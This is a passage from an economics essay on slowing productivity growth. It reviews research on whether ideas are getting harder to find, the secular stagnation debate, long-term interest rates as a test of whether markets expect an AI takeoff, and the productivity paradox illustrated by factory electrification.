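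They found much the same in farming and medicine. Crop yields grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, but research to improve them rose 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. For cancer and heart disease, they measured progress by the years of life saved by lower death rates, and research effort by the number of scientific papers or clinical trials. The table gives both results where they used two measures of effort.

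| Case | Period | Change in research productivity, % a year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3 | 13 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 10 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9 or −6.2 | 7 or 11 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3 or −4.4 | 9 or 16 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1 or −3.3 | 11 or 21 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4 or +1.3 | 21 or never |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5 | 20 |
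| Cancer | 1975–2006 | −0.6 or −5.7 | 116 or 12 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7 or −7.2 | 19 or 10 |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | −11.1 | 6 |

The evidence that research productivity fell is more convincing than the estimates of how much it fell. Cotton research became more productive on one of the two measures, and the cancer result depends heavily on whether one counts papers or trials. For two of the cancer measures, research productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so progress in a field can get easier for a while. The company figures are the least reliable, because sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research and companies tend to grow more slowly as they mature, whether or not they are running out of ideas.

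Declining returns within each field would not matter much if new fields kept replacing old ones, as electricity replaced steam and transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at the whole economy, where any gains from new fields should show up in total factor productivity (TFP). Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold while TFP growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall came from the increase in research effort, and the slowdown in TFP growth contributed a factor of less than 2.

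### The idea production function

Bloom and colleagues explained the pattern with an equation that Charles Jones, one of the four economists behind the paper, had put forward in the 1990s:

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant that sets the scale. β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets as technology advances. If β is zero, the last term equals 1 and the equation becomes Romer's model. If β is positive, each researcher adds a smaller percentage to technology as A rises.

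It follows that steady growth needs ever more researchers. For the growth rate to stay constant, S × A^(−β) must stay constant too, so S has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. In growth rates:

growth of research effort = β × growth of technology

Bloom and colleagues estimated β by dividing the rate at which research productivity fell by the rate at which technology grew. For chips this is about 7 divided by 35, or 0.2. For the whole economy it is about 5 divided by 1.5, or a little over 3 (their exact figure is 3.4). Although research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, chips had much weaker diminishing returns. Each doubling of chip density required only about 15 per cent more researchers to keep density growing at the same rate, but density doubled more than twenty times. With a β of 3, each doubling of TFP requires eight times as many researchers to keep TFP growth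 steady.

An economy with a β of 3 can raise its growth rate only temporarily by hiring more researchers. If a country doubles its research effort once and then lets it grow at the old rate, TFP growth doubles at first but gradually returns to its previous rate. TFP ends up about 26 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been (the cube root of 2 is 1.26). In Romer's model, the same policy would permanently double growth.

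If research effort stops growing, the equation predicts a slow decline in TFP growth. A rate of 1.5 per cent a year would fall to 0.75 per cent after 22 years and to less than 0.3 per cent after a century. TFP would still rise by about three-quarters over that century, but at a steady 1.5 per cent it would have more than quadrupled.

The equation therefore implies slow long-run growth as long as people do the research. The share of workers in research cannot rise for ever, so eventually the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population. If the population grows by 0.5 per cent a year and β is 3, TFP grows by less than 0.2 per cent a year. Nothing in the equation requires S to consist of people, which is why models where machines do the research also use it.

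"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" supports Cowen's claim that new discoveries take more research effort than old ones, but it doesn't show that the easy ones ran out around 1970. By its figures, research productivity fell about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s, when American growth was at its strongest, and rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s. A steady increase in difficulty since the 1930s cannot by itself explain why growth dropped suddenly after 1973 and again after 2004. Bloom and colleagues suggested that slower growth in research effort might have contributed to the latest slowdown, but they did not test this.

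### What counts as an idea

The most basic objection concerns the definition of an "idea". Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, pointed out that the chip result depends on this definition. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea is assumed to raise the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea is assumed to add a fixed number. They also noticed that Bloom and colleagues changed the definition within their paper, using percentage growth for chips and crops but extra years of life for medicine, because life expectancy tends to rise by a constant amount.

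Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that they were studying exponential growth because living standards had grown exponentially for more than a century. If adding a fixed number of years to life expectancy takes exponentially more research, raising it by a constant percentage must be harder still. This is a good answer, though it makes the paper's title misleading. They had acknowledged in the working paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be more accurate. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, still questioned why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. It is the natural benchmark for forecasting incomes, because forecasters measure growth in per cent.

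The objection applies more strongly to the comparison between chips and the whole economy, because β depends on the unit used to measure progress. If one measured chips by the square root of their density, the growth rate would halve and β would double to 0.4, with no change in the industry. Chips probably have weaker diminishing returns than most technologies, but the ratio of 3.4 to 0.2 doesn't measure how much weaker.

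### Whether the studies miscount research

The rise in research effort may be overstated. Intel did research on much more than packing transistors onto processors. Semiconductors made up 75 per cent of its patents in 1970 but only 8 per cent by 2010. When Bloom and colleagues scaled each company's research by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, the increase fell from 18-fold to 8-fold.

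Guzey and colleagues then showed how a few more assumptions could remove the rest of the increase. If half of the remaining semiconductor research was about other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the increase would fall to 4-fold. If the best engineers had also left for software companies, so that the average chip researcher produced a quarter as many ideas, the increase would disappear. If the older companies had also become twice as bureaucratic, chip ideas would have become easier to find. Guzey and colleagues had little evidence for the sizes of these three adjustments and did not believe the result. They called it extremely unlikely that research needs had stayed constant, and meant only to show that the figure of 18 is fragile.

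Talent is the most serious of these problems. Dividing by wages corrects for less able researchers only if pay reflects ability, and often it doesn't. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, soon to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 22 per cent more than the average man with a degree. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ekerdt and Wu that makes a similar point about the whole economy. As more people move into research, the average researcher becomes less suited to the work, and measured research productivity falls. That decline is temporary, so anyone who attributes it to scarce ideas will estimate too high a β and forecast too little growth.

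Duplication could have a similar effect, because two laboratories pursuing the same discovery may produce only one idea. Bloom and colleagues responded that research productivity would still be falling even if the growth rate of research effort were halved. But the halving would lower β for the whole economy from about 3 to between 1.5 and 2, which matters a great deal for long-run forecasts.

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (2022), the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey disputed the conclusion drawn from the crop results. An OECD review found that other evidence broadly supported that conclusion. Broader measures of technology in American farming also show progress slowing, and changes in climate or pests don't easily explain the slowdown.

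These objections cast more doubt on the size of β than on the claim that it is above zero. For research productivity to have stayed constant since the 1930s, either the 23-fold rise in research effort must be almost entirely a measurement error, or technology must be advancing 23 times as fast as it was then. TFP growth of 1 per cent a year would have had to rise to 23 per cent. No plausible measurement error is that large. The exact value of β is much less certain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed the available methods in *Estimating Idea Production* and described such estimates as "riddled with difficulties".

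### Scarce ideas or blocked growth

Other critics accept that growth now takes more research but deny that this is because ideas are harder to find. TFP is a residual, so it responds to recessions, regulation and bad management as well as to technology. Guzey and colleagues pointed out that American TFP fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, even though technology improved. Over those years the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 per cent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years.

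New ideas also have to reach customers. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of better seeds that farmers never buy, because they haven't heard of them or don't want to take the risk. Yields would stagnate despite the plant breeders' excellent work, and Bloom and colleagues' method would show a fall in research productivity.

Fort and colleagues tried to separate the two by using patents to measure ideas directly. They linked American patents to confidential census records covering all US private employers from 1977 to 2021. They found the same puzzle in their data, as research spending had roughly tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per dollar of research had risen, by about 50 per cent according to Asterisk, although the figures vary too much to be sure of the increase. "Breakthrough" patents per dollar, meaning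 those unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones, had about tripled. In the early years, a company that raised its research spending by 10 per cent went on to get about 2.6 per cent more patents, compared with 4.8 per cent more by 2016.

Companies that increased their stock of patents faster also raised their productivity faster, and this link did not weaken over time. The part of company growth unrelated to a company's own patents declined, especially after 2002. That decline fits the timing of the latest slowdown much better than a gradual rise in research difficulty since the 1930s does.

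Regulation is one possible cause of that decline, but none of this evidence isolates its effect. Fort and colleagues listed regulation and changes in market structure as factors that the standard equation leaves out, and suggested that companies might also be benefiting less from each other's ideas. Asterisk attributes the decline to markets, citing Decker and colleagues, who found that productive companies had stopped gaining ground on less productive ones, and Akcigit and Ates, who found that companies behind the leader in their industry had become less likely to catch up. Regulations that keep out new competitors could produce this pattern, but so could the market power of large companies or investors who are worse at spotting promising companies. Asterisk says it doesn't know which is responsible. The cause matters for policy because a government could repeal a bad rule but could do little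 about a real shortage of discoveries.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas. Many ideas are never patented, and the patent office's standards can change, although Fort and colleagues allowed for changes that affected all companies equally. Even a steady number of patents per researcher would not support Romer's model if each patent adds a fixed amount to knowledge, because that amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing total and the model needs a constant percentage. On the same assumption, rising patents per researcher imply a β below 1, but not necessarily zero. If β is 0.5, research effort has to grow by only 0.75 per cent a year to keep TFP growth at 1.5 per cent a year, compared with 4.5 per cent if β is 3.

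## Secular stagnation: the argument that demand was too weak

Gordon and Cowen thought that rich countries were running out of ways to produce more per hour. Lawrence Summers argued that these countries were failing to use the capacity they already had, because people and companies wanted to save more than anyone wanted to invest. He called this secular stagnation ("secular" here means long-lasting). Such an economy can have plenty of new ideas but too few customers, so government spending could help it, though it would do little for Gordon's problem.

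### From Hansen to Summers

The phrase "secular stagnation" came from the Harvard economist Alvin Hansen. He used it in passing in 1934 and developed it in his 1938 presidential address to the American Economic Association, when unemployment was still very high (Backhouse and Boianovsky, 2015). In the published address, *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939), Hansen described "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and depressions that leave a hard core of unemployment.

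Hansen reasoned that an economy reaches full employment only if investment fills the gap between what it can produce and what people choose to consume. In the nineteenth century, investment went into houses for a growing population, railways for new territory, and industries created by inventions. By 1938 the frontier had closed. The American population had grown by 16 million in the 1920s but was growing only half as fast in the 1930s. Hansen estimated that population growth had accounted for about 60 per cent of American investment in the late nineteenth century, so the slowdown removed a large use for savings. Technology was the remaining source of investment, and he could see no new industry on the scale of the railway or the car.

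Hansen therefore wanted invention to speed up. Economists usually value new technology because it raises output per hour, but he valued it because new industries need factories, machines and roads, and building them puts savings to use. He doubted that cheap credit alone would lead to this investment, since companies invest when they expect a profit.

Hansen cited forecasts that the population would grow by only about a third as much in the 1940s as in the 1920s, but it grew by about 19 million, and the post-war economy boomed. Backhouse and Boianovsky found that academic journals used the term "secular stagnation" more and more until 1950, then gradually stopped using it.

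Summers revived the idea of secular stagnation at an International Monetary Fund conference on 8 November 2013. He pointed out that even the huge housing bubble before 2008 had not made the American economy overheat. Although financial markets had recovered from the panic within a year or two, the share of adults in work had barely risen four years later. He argued that if the economy needed a bubble to grow at an ordinary pace, demand must have been weak for some time.

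### How too much saving holds output down

The argument depends on the natural rate of interest, also called the neutral rate. This is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) at which the economy is at full employment with stable inflation. Lower interest rates discourage saving and encourage borrowing, so in normal times a central bank can deal with weak demand by cutting them. In secular stagnation it runs out of room:

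1. **People want to save more.** The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor, so rising inequality increases saving. Workers who expect a long retirement also put more aside.
2. **Companies want to invest less.** A slowly growing workforce needs fewer new offices and homes, computers keep getting cheaper, and some digital companies need hardly any equipment. Summers liked to point out that in 2014 the messaging service WhatsApp was worth more than Sony.
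3. **The natural rate falls.** Suppose that saving and investment would now balance only at a real rate of −3 per cent.
4. **The central bank cannot get there.** People can always hold cash, which pays zero, so the bank cannot push interest rates far below zero. If inflation is 1 per cent, the lowest real rate it can reach is about −1 per cent, two points too high.
5. **Output falls short of capacity.** At −1 per cent, people still want to save more than companies want to borrow. The money they don't spend is income that somebody else doesn't earn. Companies cut production and jobs, and incomes fall until people can no longer afford the extra saving.

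Falling inflation makes this worse. If inflation drops from 1 per cent to zero, the lowest possible real rate rises from −1 per cent to zero, just when the economy needs it to fall. In an ordinary recession, the natural rate soon recovers and the problem goes away. Summers thought there was a strong possibility that the natural rate would stay negative for a long time. *A brief history of secular stagnation* (Boianovsky, 2015) notes that Christine Lagarde at the IMF and Janet Yellen at the Federal Reserve took the idea seriously, but Ben Bernanke, Yellen's predecessor, dismissed it.

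### Rachel and Summers's estimates

Nobody can observe the natural rate, so economists infer it. Rachel and Summers (2019), in *On Secular Stagnation in the Industrialized World*, estimated a single rate for all the industrial countries. In the conference version, *On falling neutral real rates, fiscal policy, and the risk of secular stagnation* (2019), they justified this by arguing that capital moves freely between these countries and that their combined balance with the rest of the world changes relatively little.

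They used a standard statistical model to estimate the natural rate from output and inflation. If both stay weak despite low interest rates, the model gives a natural rate that is lower still. They also looked at yields on inflation-linked government bonds. Both methods suggested that the natural rate had fallen by at least 3 percentage points over a generation.

Rachel and Summers then estimated how far the natural rate would have fallen without government support. Government borrowing absorbs private savings, while state pensions and public health care reduce people's need to save. They combined estimates from earlier research with two simulated economies, one with people at different stages of life and the other with people who saved because their future income was uncertain. They concluded that without the growth in debt and social programmes, the natural rate might have fallen by as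 much as 7 percentage points since the 1970s. Retirement Income Journal's *Rates would be negative without government debt and deficits* (2019) quotes a related estimate that saving in the rich countries would have exceeded investment by 9 to 14 per cent of GDP if real rates had not fallen over the past half-century.

In *Responding to some of the critiques of our paper on secular stagnation*, Summers (2019) concluded that stagnation and underemployment would result from policies most people would call normal, with real interest rates around 2 per cent, budgets balanced before interest payments and stable financial markets. In *Public boost and private drag* (2019), he and Rachel argued that governments would have to tolerate larger deficits, rely on unconventional monetary policy or find ways to encourage private investment.

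The 7-point estimate is much less secure than the 3-point one because it describes a world in which governments never expanded pensions and health care, and nobody knows how households would have behaved there. The statistical model also cannot identify why demand was weak. Its estimate of the natural rate would be low whether people had a chronic desire to save or were slowly recovering from a financial crisis.

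### The saving glut and the debt supercycle

Bernanke set out his own explanation in a 2005 speech. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, oil exporters and many developing countries began to save more than they invested at home. They lent the difference abroad, especially to the United States. This "global saving glut" pushed down interest rates everywhere. Bernanke's explanation also made low rates look less permanent, because those countries could change their policies.

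In 2015, Ben Bernanke raised an objection to Summers's argument. If people expected real interest rates to stay negative for ever, almost any investment would be profitable, even flattening the Rocky Mountains to save a little fuel for the trains that cross them. Bernanke had learned this example from his teacher Paul Samuelson. But construction projects are risky and government bonds are not, so companies can demand a return of 10 per cent from a new factory while savers accept almost nothing from the Treasury.

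Summers saw the glut as one source of the excess saving, but he didn't think it was enough to explain it. Demand was also weak in Europe and Japan, so the United States could not make up for weak demand at home by exporting more to them. Slow Boring's *Larry Summers isn’t worried about secular stagnation anymore* describes his 2016 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which challenged both Bernanke and Gordon. Summers accepted that Gordon was probably right about slow growth in productive capacity. But he argued that if a shortage of supply were the main problem, inflation should have been rising, and it had been falling. The falling inflation is good evidence that demand was short in those years, but it doesn't count against Gordon's productivity forecast, because demand can fall short of capacity even when capacity is growing slowly.

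Kenneth Rogoff, also at Harvard, blamed what he called a debt supercycle, in which households and banks borrow too much during a boom, a financial crisis follows, and spending stays weak for years while they repay their debts. In VoxEU's *Debt supercycle, not secular stagnation* (2015), he argued that growth might recover once the supercycle ended. Equitable Growth's *Thinking About Ken Rogoff* quotes his complaint that the secular stagnation view "does not capture the heart attack". Rogoff also warned against reading too much into low government bond yields, because new regulations had made it hard for smaller and riskier borrowers to get credit.

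Summers replied that the 2008 crisis could not explain the fall in real interest rates, which had begun long before it. He also thought that the build-up of debt, which Rogoff saw as the cause, was a symptom of excess saving, which had made borrowing cheap. Rogoff wrote that the two views differed little on public spending that raises future growth. They differed more on how long the weakness would last.

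### Weak demand and slow productivity

Secular stagnation could also help explain the productivity slowdown. Companies that cannot sell all they can produce have little reason to buy new machines or pay for research, and people who spend years out of work lose skills. Summers called this an inverse of Say's law, the doctrine that supply creates its own demand. In his version, a lack of demand eventually creates a lack of supply. The weak capital deepening that Goldin and colleagues found fits this account.

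The timing of the slowdown doesn't fit the weak-demand argument well, because it began while Americans were borrowing heavily and building houses rapidly. Lindsey (2015), in *Understanding the Growth Slowdown*, describes research by John Fernald and his colleagues that adjusted productivity for how intensively companies were using their workers and machines. They still found that the slowdown had begun before the recession, and concluded that its causes were structural. Weak demand probably didn't start the slowdown, though it may have prolonged it.

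Gordon connected the two ideas from the other direction. He wrote the chapter *Secular Stagnation Meets the Headwinds* for a 2014 collection on Summers's thesis and returned to the subject the following year. He argued that when the workforce and productivity grow slowly, companies need fewer new buildings and machines. The drop in investment weakens demand, and the lack of new equipment then slows productivity further, so Gordon's and Summers's explanations could both be right.

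They would still disagree about how much governments could achieve by spending more. Suppose output is 5 per cent below capacity. Closing the gap over five years would add about 1 percentage point a year to growth, but only until the gap closed. Even ending secular stagnation completely would therefore leave Gordon's long-run forecast largely unchanged, unless the extra investment also raised productivity growth.

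### After 2021

During the pandemic, governments borrowed and spent on a scale that Summers's critics and supporters had previously only debated. American inflation rose above 9 per cent in mid-2022, and the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero to more than 5 per cent in under 18 months. Summers had warned in early 2021 that the stimulus was too large. By 2023 he guessed that secular stagnation would not return, while Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, published an article titled *Secular Stagnation is Not Over*. Obstfeld, who later held the same post, quotes both.

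Higher interest rates are consistent with the mechanism, because Rachel and Summers had said that government borrowing raises the natural rate, and governments had just borrowed enormous sums. But they had also predicted that the industrial world would remain highly prone to secular stagnation "for the foreseeable future", and within about two years inflation was the bigger danger.

Rogoff (2024) returned to the argument with more evidence in *Debt Supercycle versus Secular Stagnation*. The real yield on ten-year American inflation-linked bonds fell by almost 3.5 percentage points between June 2007 and November 2012, and averaged around zero from 2012 to 2021. Rogoff doubted that ageing or productivity, which change slowly, could cause such a sudden drop. He also drew on interest-rate records that he, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing had assembled for eight countries, some going back centuries.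 Real rates had drifted down by only 1 or 2 percentage points per century, with large swings above and below the trend, and the decade after 2012 looks like another of those swings.

Rogoff gave several reasons why interest rates had risen since the pandemic. Public and private debts were at record levels. Governments were spending more on defence and clean energy, and voters wanted more redistribution. The very old, a growing share of the population, spend their savings instead of adding to them. Investors also wanted more compensation for the risk of inflation. He admitted that after-the-fact explanations deserve caution. He was optimistic about artificial intelligence, and thought technology was more likely to advance too quickly for society to adjust than to advance too slowly.

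Rogoff's point about timing is a strong argument against ageing as the main cause, but a weaker one against Summers. If a housing bubble had been hiding a shortage of demand, real rates should also have dropped suddenly when it burst. And if low rates were an after-effect of the crisis, that effect lasted more than a decade and ended only after an enormous stimulus. In a 2023 column, Rogoff recalled having predicted seven years earlier that "in nine years, nobody will be talking about secular stagnation". The title of his 2024 paper suggests that he had become less certain. Rose, who discussed the paper at a conference, pointed out that Rogoff had changed the "not" in his 2015 title to "versus".

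### Interest rates as a test of takeoff

An expected AI takeoff should raise interest rates, whereas secular stagnation lowers them. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many investors expected AI to cause very rapid growth, lenders would be scarce and long-term real interest rates would be high.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turned this into a test, using a standard formula:

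r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ (rho) measures how much people prefer having things now to later, and σ (sigma) measures how willing they are to shift spending between years. If ρ is 1 per cent and σ is 1, growth of 1 per cent a year gives a real interest rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent a year, the threshold used for transformative AI, gives 31 per cent. Economists disagree about σ, but with 30 per cent growth even a high value of 2 gives a rate of 16 per cent.

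Real rates should also rise if investors expect AI to kill everyone, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. This makes real rates a clearer measure of whether investors expect transformative AI than share prices, which might rise or fall depending on which outcome investors expect. Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, when real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

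Their evidence for the link comes partly from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher ten-year real rates tended to be followed by higher growth over the next ten years. Surveys of forecasters in 89 countries showed a similar relationship between expected growth and real rates. But Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing found that before the Second World War the correlation between growth and real rates was weak and negative. Chow and colleagues distrust data this old, because historians have to guess what inflation lenders expected and how worried they were about default. Inflation-linked bonds avoid most of this guesswork, but they cover only a few decades, and no country in the sample came close to 30 per cent growth.

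The main objection is that rapid growth might not make people feel that they have enough. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth "is not really one thing". People who expect AI to provide ten times as much of today's food, clothing and entertainment have little reason to save, but those who expect a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to life have an excellent reason. Chow and colleagues accept this exception, citing a model by the economist Philip Trammell in which new goods keep extra money valuable however rich people become. They also acknowledge that interest rates might not rise if people care only about their income relative to everyone else's, or fear that AI could leave them poorer.

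*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) strengthens the test by modelling an economy in which AI takes over labour income and each household's share of the proceeds depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the model, competition for wealth raises interest rates substantially before the technology exists.

The test is also much better at detecting a near-certain takeoff than a moderate chance of one. Suppose the real rate is normally 2 per cent, but a takeoff in 20 years would raise it to 31 per cent. If investors were certain of the takeoff, a 30-year bond would yield about 11 per cent a year. If they thought it had a 10 per cent chance, the bond would yield about 2.3 per cent, and even a 50 per cent chance would raise the yield only to 4.1 per cent. The yield stays low because a bond is worth more to its owner if there is no takeoff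 and people are poorer, so that outcome has the most influence on the bond's price.

Long-term real rates are now much higher than when Chow and colleagues first wrote. The ten-year real yield in the United States was 2.91 per cent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), an article on the German financial site Aktiencheck, reported that a November auction of ten-year inflation-linked bonds produced the highest yield since July 2002. The same site's *US-Anleihen* (2026) put the 30-year yield at 3.19 per cent on 23 November. In the example above, that 30-year yield would be consistent with a takeoff probability of roughly one in three, but also with a probability of zero if the normal rate were 3.2 per cent instead of 2.

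Investors' views about AI may have contributed to the rise, but there are more ordinary explanations. Ten-year real yields rose by a quarter of a percentage point in four trading days in November, and another Aktiencheck report, also titled *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributed this to expectations that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates to control inflation. In forecasts compiled by Haver Analytics in 2026, economists expected higher real policy rates than they had in January, but they still expected the Fed to cut rates eventually. Current yields are not unprecedented either. Real Investment Advice's *Three percent real TIPS yields boring but valuable* (2026) reports that yields on 30-year inflation-linked bonds peaked at 4.40 per cent between 1998 and 2001, during the dot-com boom and its collapse.

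## The view that technology pays off late: the productivity paradox and the J-curve

The main optimists among economists accepted the weak productivity figures that Gordon and Cowen relied on, but drew a different conclusion. They argued that a major technology takes decades to raise output because companies have to reorganise their work before they get much out of it, so slow growth is normal in the early years. Economists call the combination of rapid visible progress and weak measured growth a productivity paradox, and they had already seen one with computers.

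### Solow's remark and the electric factory

Solow (1987) gave the paradox its best-known statement in a book review, *We'd Better Watch Out*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He was reviewing *Manufacturing Matters*, in which Stephen Cohen and John Zysman claimed that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing and that American industry had failed to take advantage of it. They added that they didn't need to show a break in productivity growth, because the results would depend on how well companies used the machines. Solow called this a cop-out. He wrote that everyone felt a technological revolution had happened, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan.

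One possible answer was that computers were not really everywhere, since they made up only a small share of GDP and of the country's capital. Triplett (1999) included this among the common explanations in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. A small share limits how much computers can add to growth. In growth accounting, if computers earn 1 per cent of national income and the stock of them grows by 20 per cent a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which is easy to miss.

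Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, gave a more hopeful answer. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he compared computers with the electric generators and motors of a century earlier. Inventors had produced working light bulbs by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's summary of the argument, *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*.

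David's explanation was the layout of factories. A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed little else. Later they installed several motors, each driving a group of machines through a shorter shaft. The largest gains came when every machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order materials moved through the factory. They could also put up lighter buildings, because the walls no longer had to support the shafts, and alter one department without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that the extra output from each worker and machine mattered more than the energy saved.

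David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, showed that the benefits of electricity arrived suddenly. Electricity supplied just over half of the power in American factories in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew by 0.2 per cent a year in the decade before 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year in the decade after. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. Factories had waited partly because replacing old equipment that still worked didn't pay, and partly because power from the grid became cheap only after about 1914.

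Electricity probably wasn't the only cause of the American jump. Mass immigration from Europe ended in the same period, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright argued that this pushed employers to hire more carefully and keep their workers longer, which suited the new factories. In Britain, where factories also electrified between the wars, TFP growth in manufacturing rose only from 0.6 to 1.9 per cent a year. Japan's rate roughly doubled in the 1920s, to 4.3 per cent, and then fell back. All three countries sped up as they electrified, which is decent evidence that electricity helped, but the very large American jump must have had other causes too.

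David and Wright took the breadth of the American surge as a sign of a common technological cause. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), thought it reflected a country unusually willing to let new companies destroy old ones. Better data might have settled the question, but *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains that economists were left with little information on individual factories because the original manufacturing census records were destroyed.

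Electricity is now the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Such technologies pay off late because the industries that use them have to make further inventions. The label is easily overused. David and Wright noted that lists of such technologies had grown to include lasers and the factory system, and worried that history might not be long enough for so many revolutions. David (1989) had warned that the analogy between computers and electricity would have many limitations if people took it very literally.

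After 1995 American productivity growth nearly doubled, and the analogy looked right. In March 2000 Solow told the *New York Times* that "You can now see computers in the productivity statistics", a remark quoted in a reader's comment on Yoram's blog post *Solow's computer age quote*. In the conversation *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* (Krugman, 2025), the economist Paul Krugman recalled that around 1997 and 1998 he and his colleagues were saying that David had been right. He had expected the improvement to last much longer than it did. By about 2005 productivity growth had slowed again, although broadband was spreading and the iPhone was about to appear.

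### The Second Machine Age

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee responded to this new slowdown with *The Second Machine Age* (2014), which argued that computers were beginning to multiply mental power as the steam engine and its successors had multiplied physical power. In his slides *Prospects for Growth in the Second Machine Age* (2015), Brynjolfsson gave three reasons to expect faster growth: computing power was improving exponentially, people could copy digital goods perfectly at almost no cost, and innovations "don't get used up, they multiply", because each one can become a component of others.

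The claim that innovations multiply contradicts Cowen's picture of low-hanging fruit, but it answers Bloom and colleagues less well, because inventors may have more components to combine every year and still need more researchers to achieve the same percentage improvement. Recent productivity figures also weakened Brynjolfsson and McAfee's case. Starr, reviewing their book for the *New Republic*, noted that its title implied an effect on growth comparable to the industrial revolution's, although the advances of recent decades had not yet produced sustained gains in productivity.

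Brynjolfsson and Gordon took their disagreement to a wider public in February 2013, when they gave opposing talks and debated on stage at the TED conference in California. Gordon presented his headwinds and his choice between indoor plumbing and recent electronics. Brynjolfsson told the story of the electric factories and argued that people were mistaking the growing pains of a reorganised economy for the end of growth. He shared some of the pessimists' worries about incomes, and warned in a 2015 slide that no economic law guarantees that most people will benefit from digital progress.

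### Four explanations for the modern paradox

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson made the optimists' fullest case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), first circulated in 2017. They were puzzled that productivity growth had fallen by half while the best image-recognition systems had cut their error rate on a standard test from over 30 per cent in 2010 to less than 5 per cent in 2016, roughly the human level. They considered four explanations: false hopes, mismeasurement, gains captured by a few, and slow implementation.

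**False hopes.** The technology may be less important than its admirers think. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky was wrong when he predicted in 1967 that people would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought it too early to conclude this about machine learning, because even a few plausible uses would noticeably raise productivity. About 3.5 million Americans drove vehicles for a living in 2016. If driverless vehicles reduced that number to 1.5 million, the private sector could produce the same output with 120 million workers instead of 122 million. Output per worker would rise by 1.7 per cent, or 0.17 percentage points a year over a decade. Software that replaced 60 per cent of the country's 2.2 million call-centre workers would add about another 0.1 points a year.

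They also denied that recent slow growth was a reason to expect more slow growth. Using American data since 1948, they compared average productivity growth in each ten-year period with growth in the next ten years. An extra percentage point of growth in one decade was associated with less than 0.1 extra points in the next, and past growth explained under 1 per cent of the variation. This is a problem for forecasts that simply extend a recent trend, as Gordon's partly did. But 70 years contain only about seven separate decades, so the test could easily miss a moderate link. Nor does the test support predictions of a boom, because their equation, taken literally, predicts growth of about 2 per cent a year whether the previous decade was good or bad.

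**Mismeasurement.** If the statistics miss the benefits of new technology, the slowdown could be an illusion. These optimists rejected that explanation mainly because of a test by Syverson, who put the output missing in 2015 at $2.7 trillion and found that free digital services could account for less than a third of it. *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock, 2020) reports that the gap had reached about $4.2 trillion by the end of 2019.

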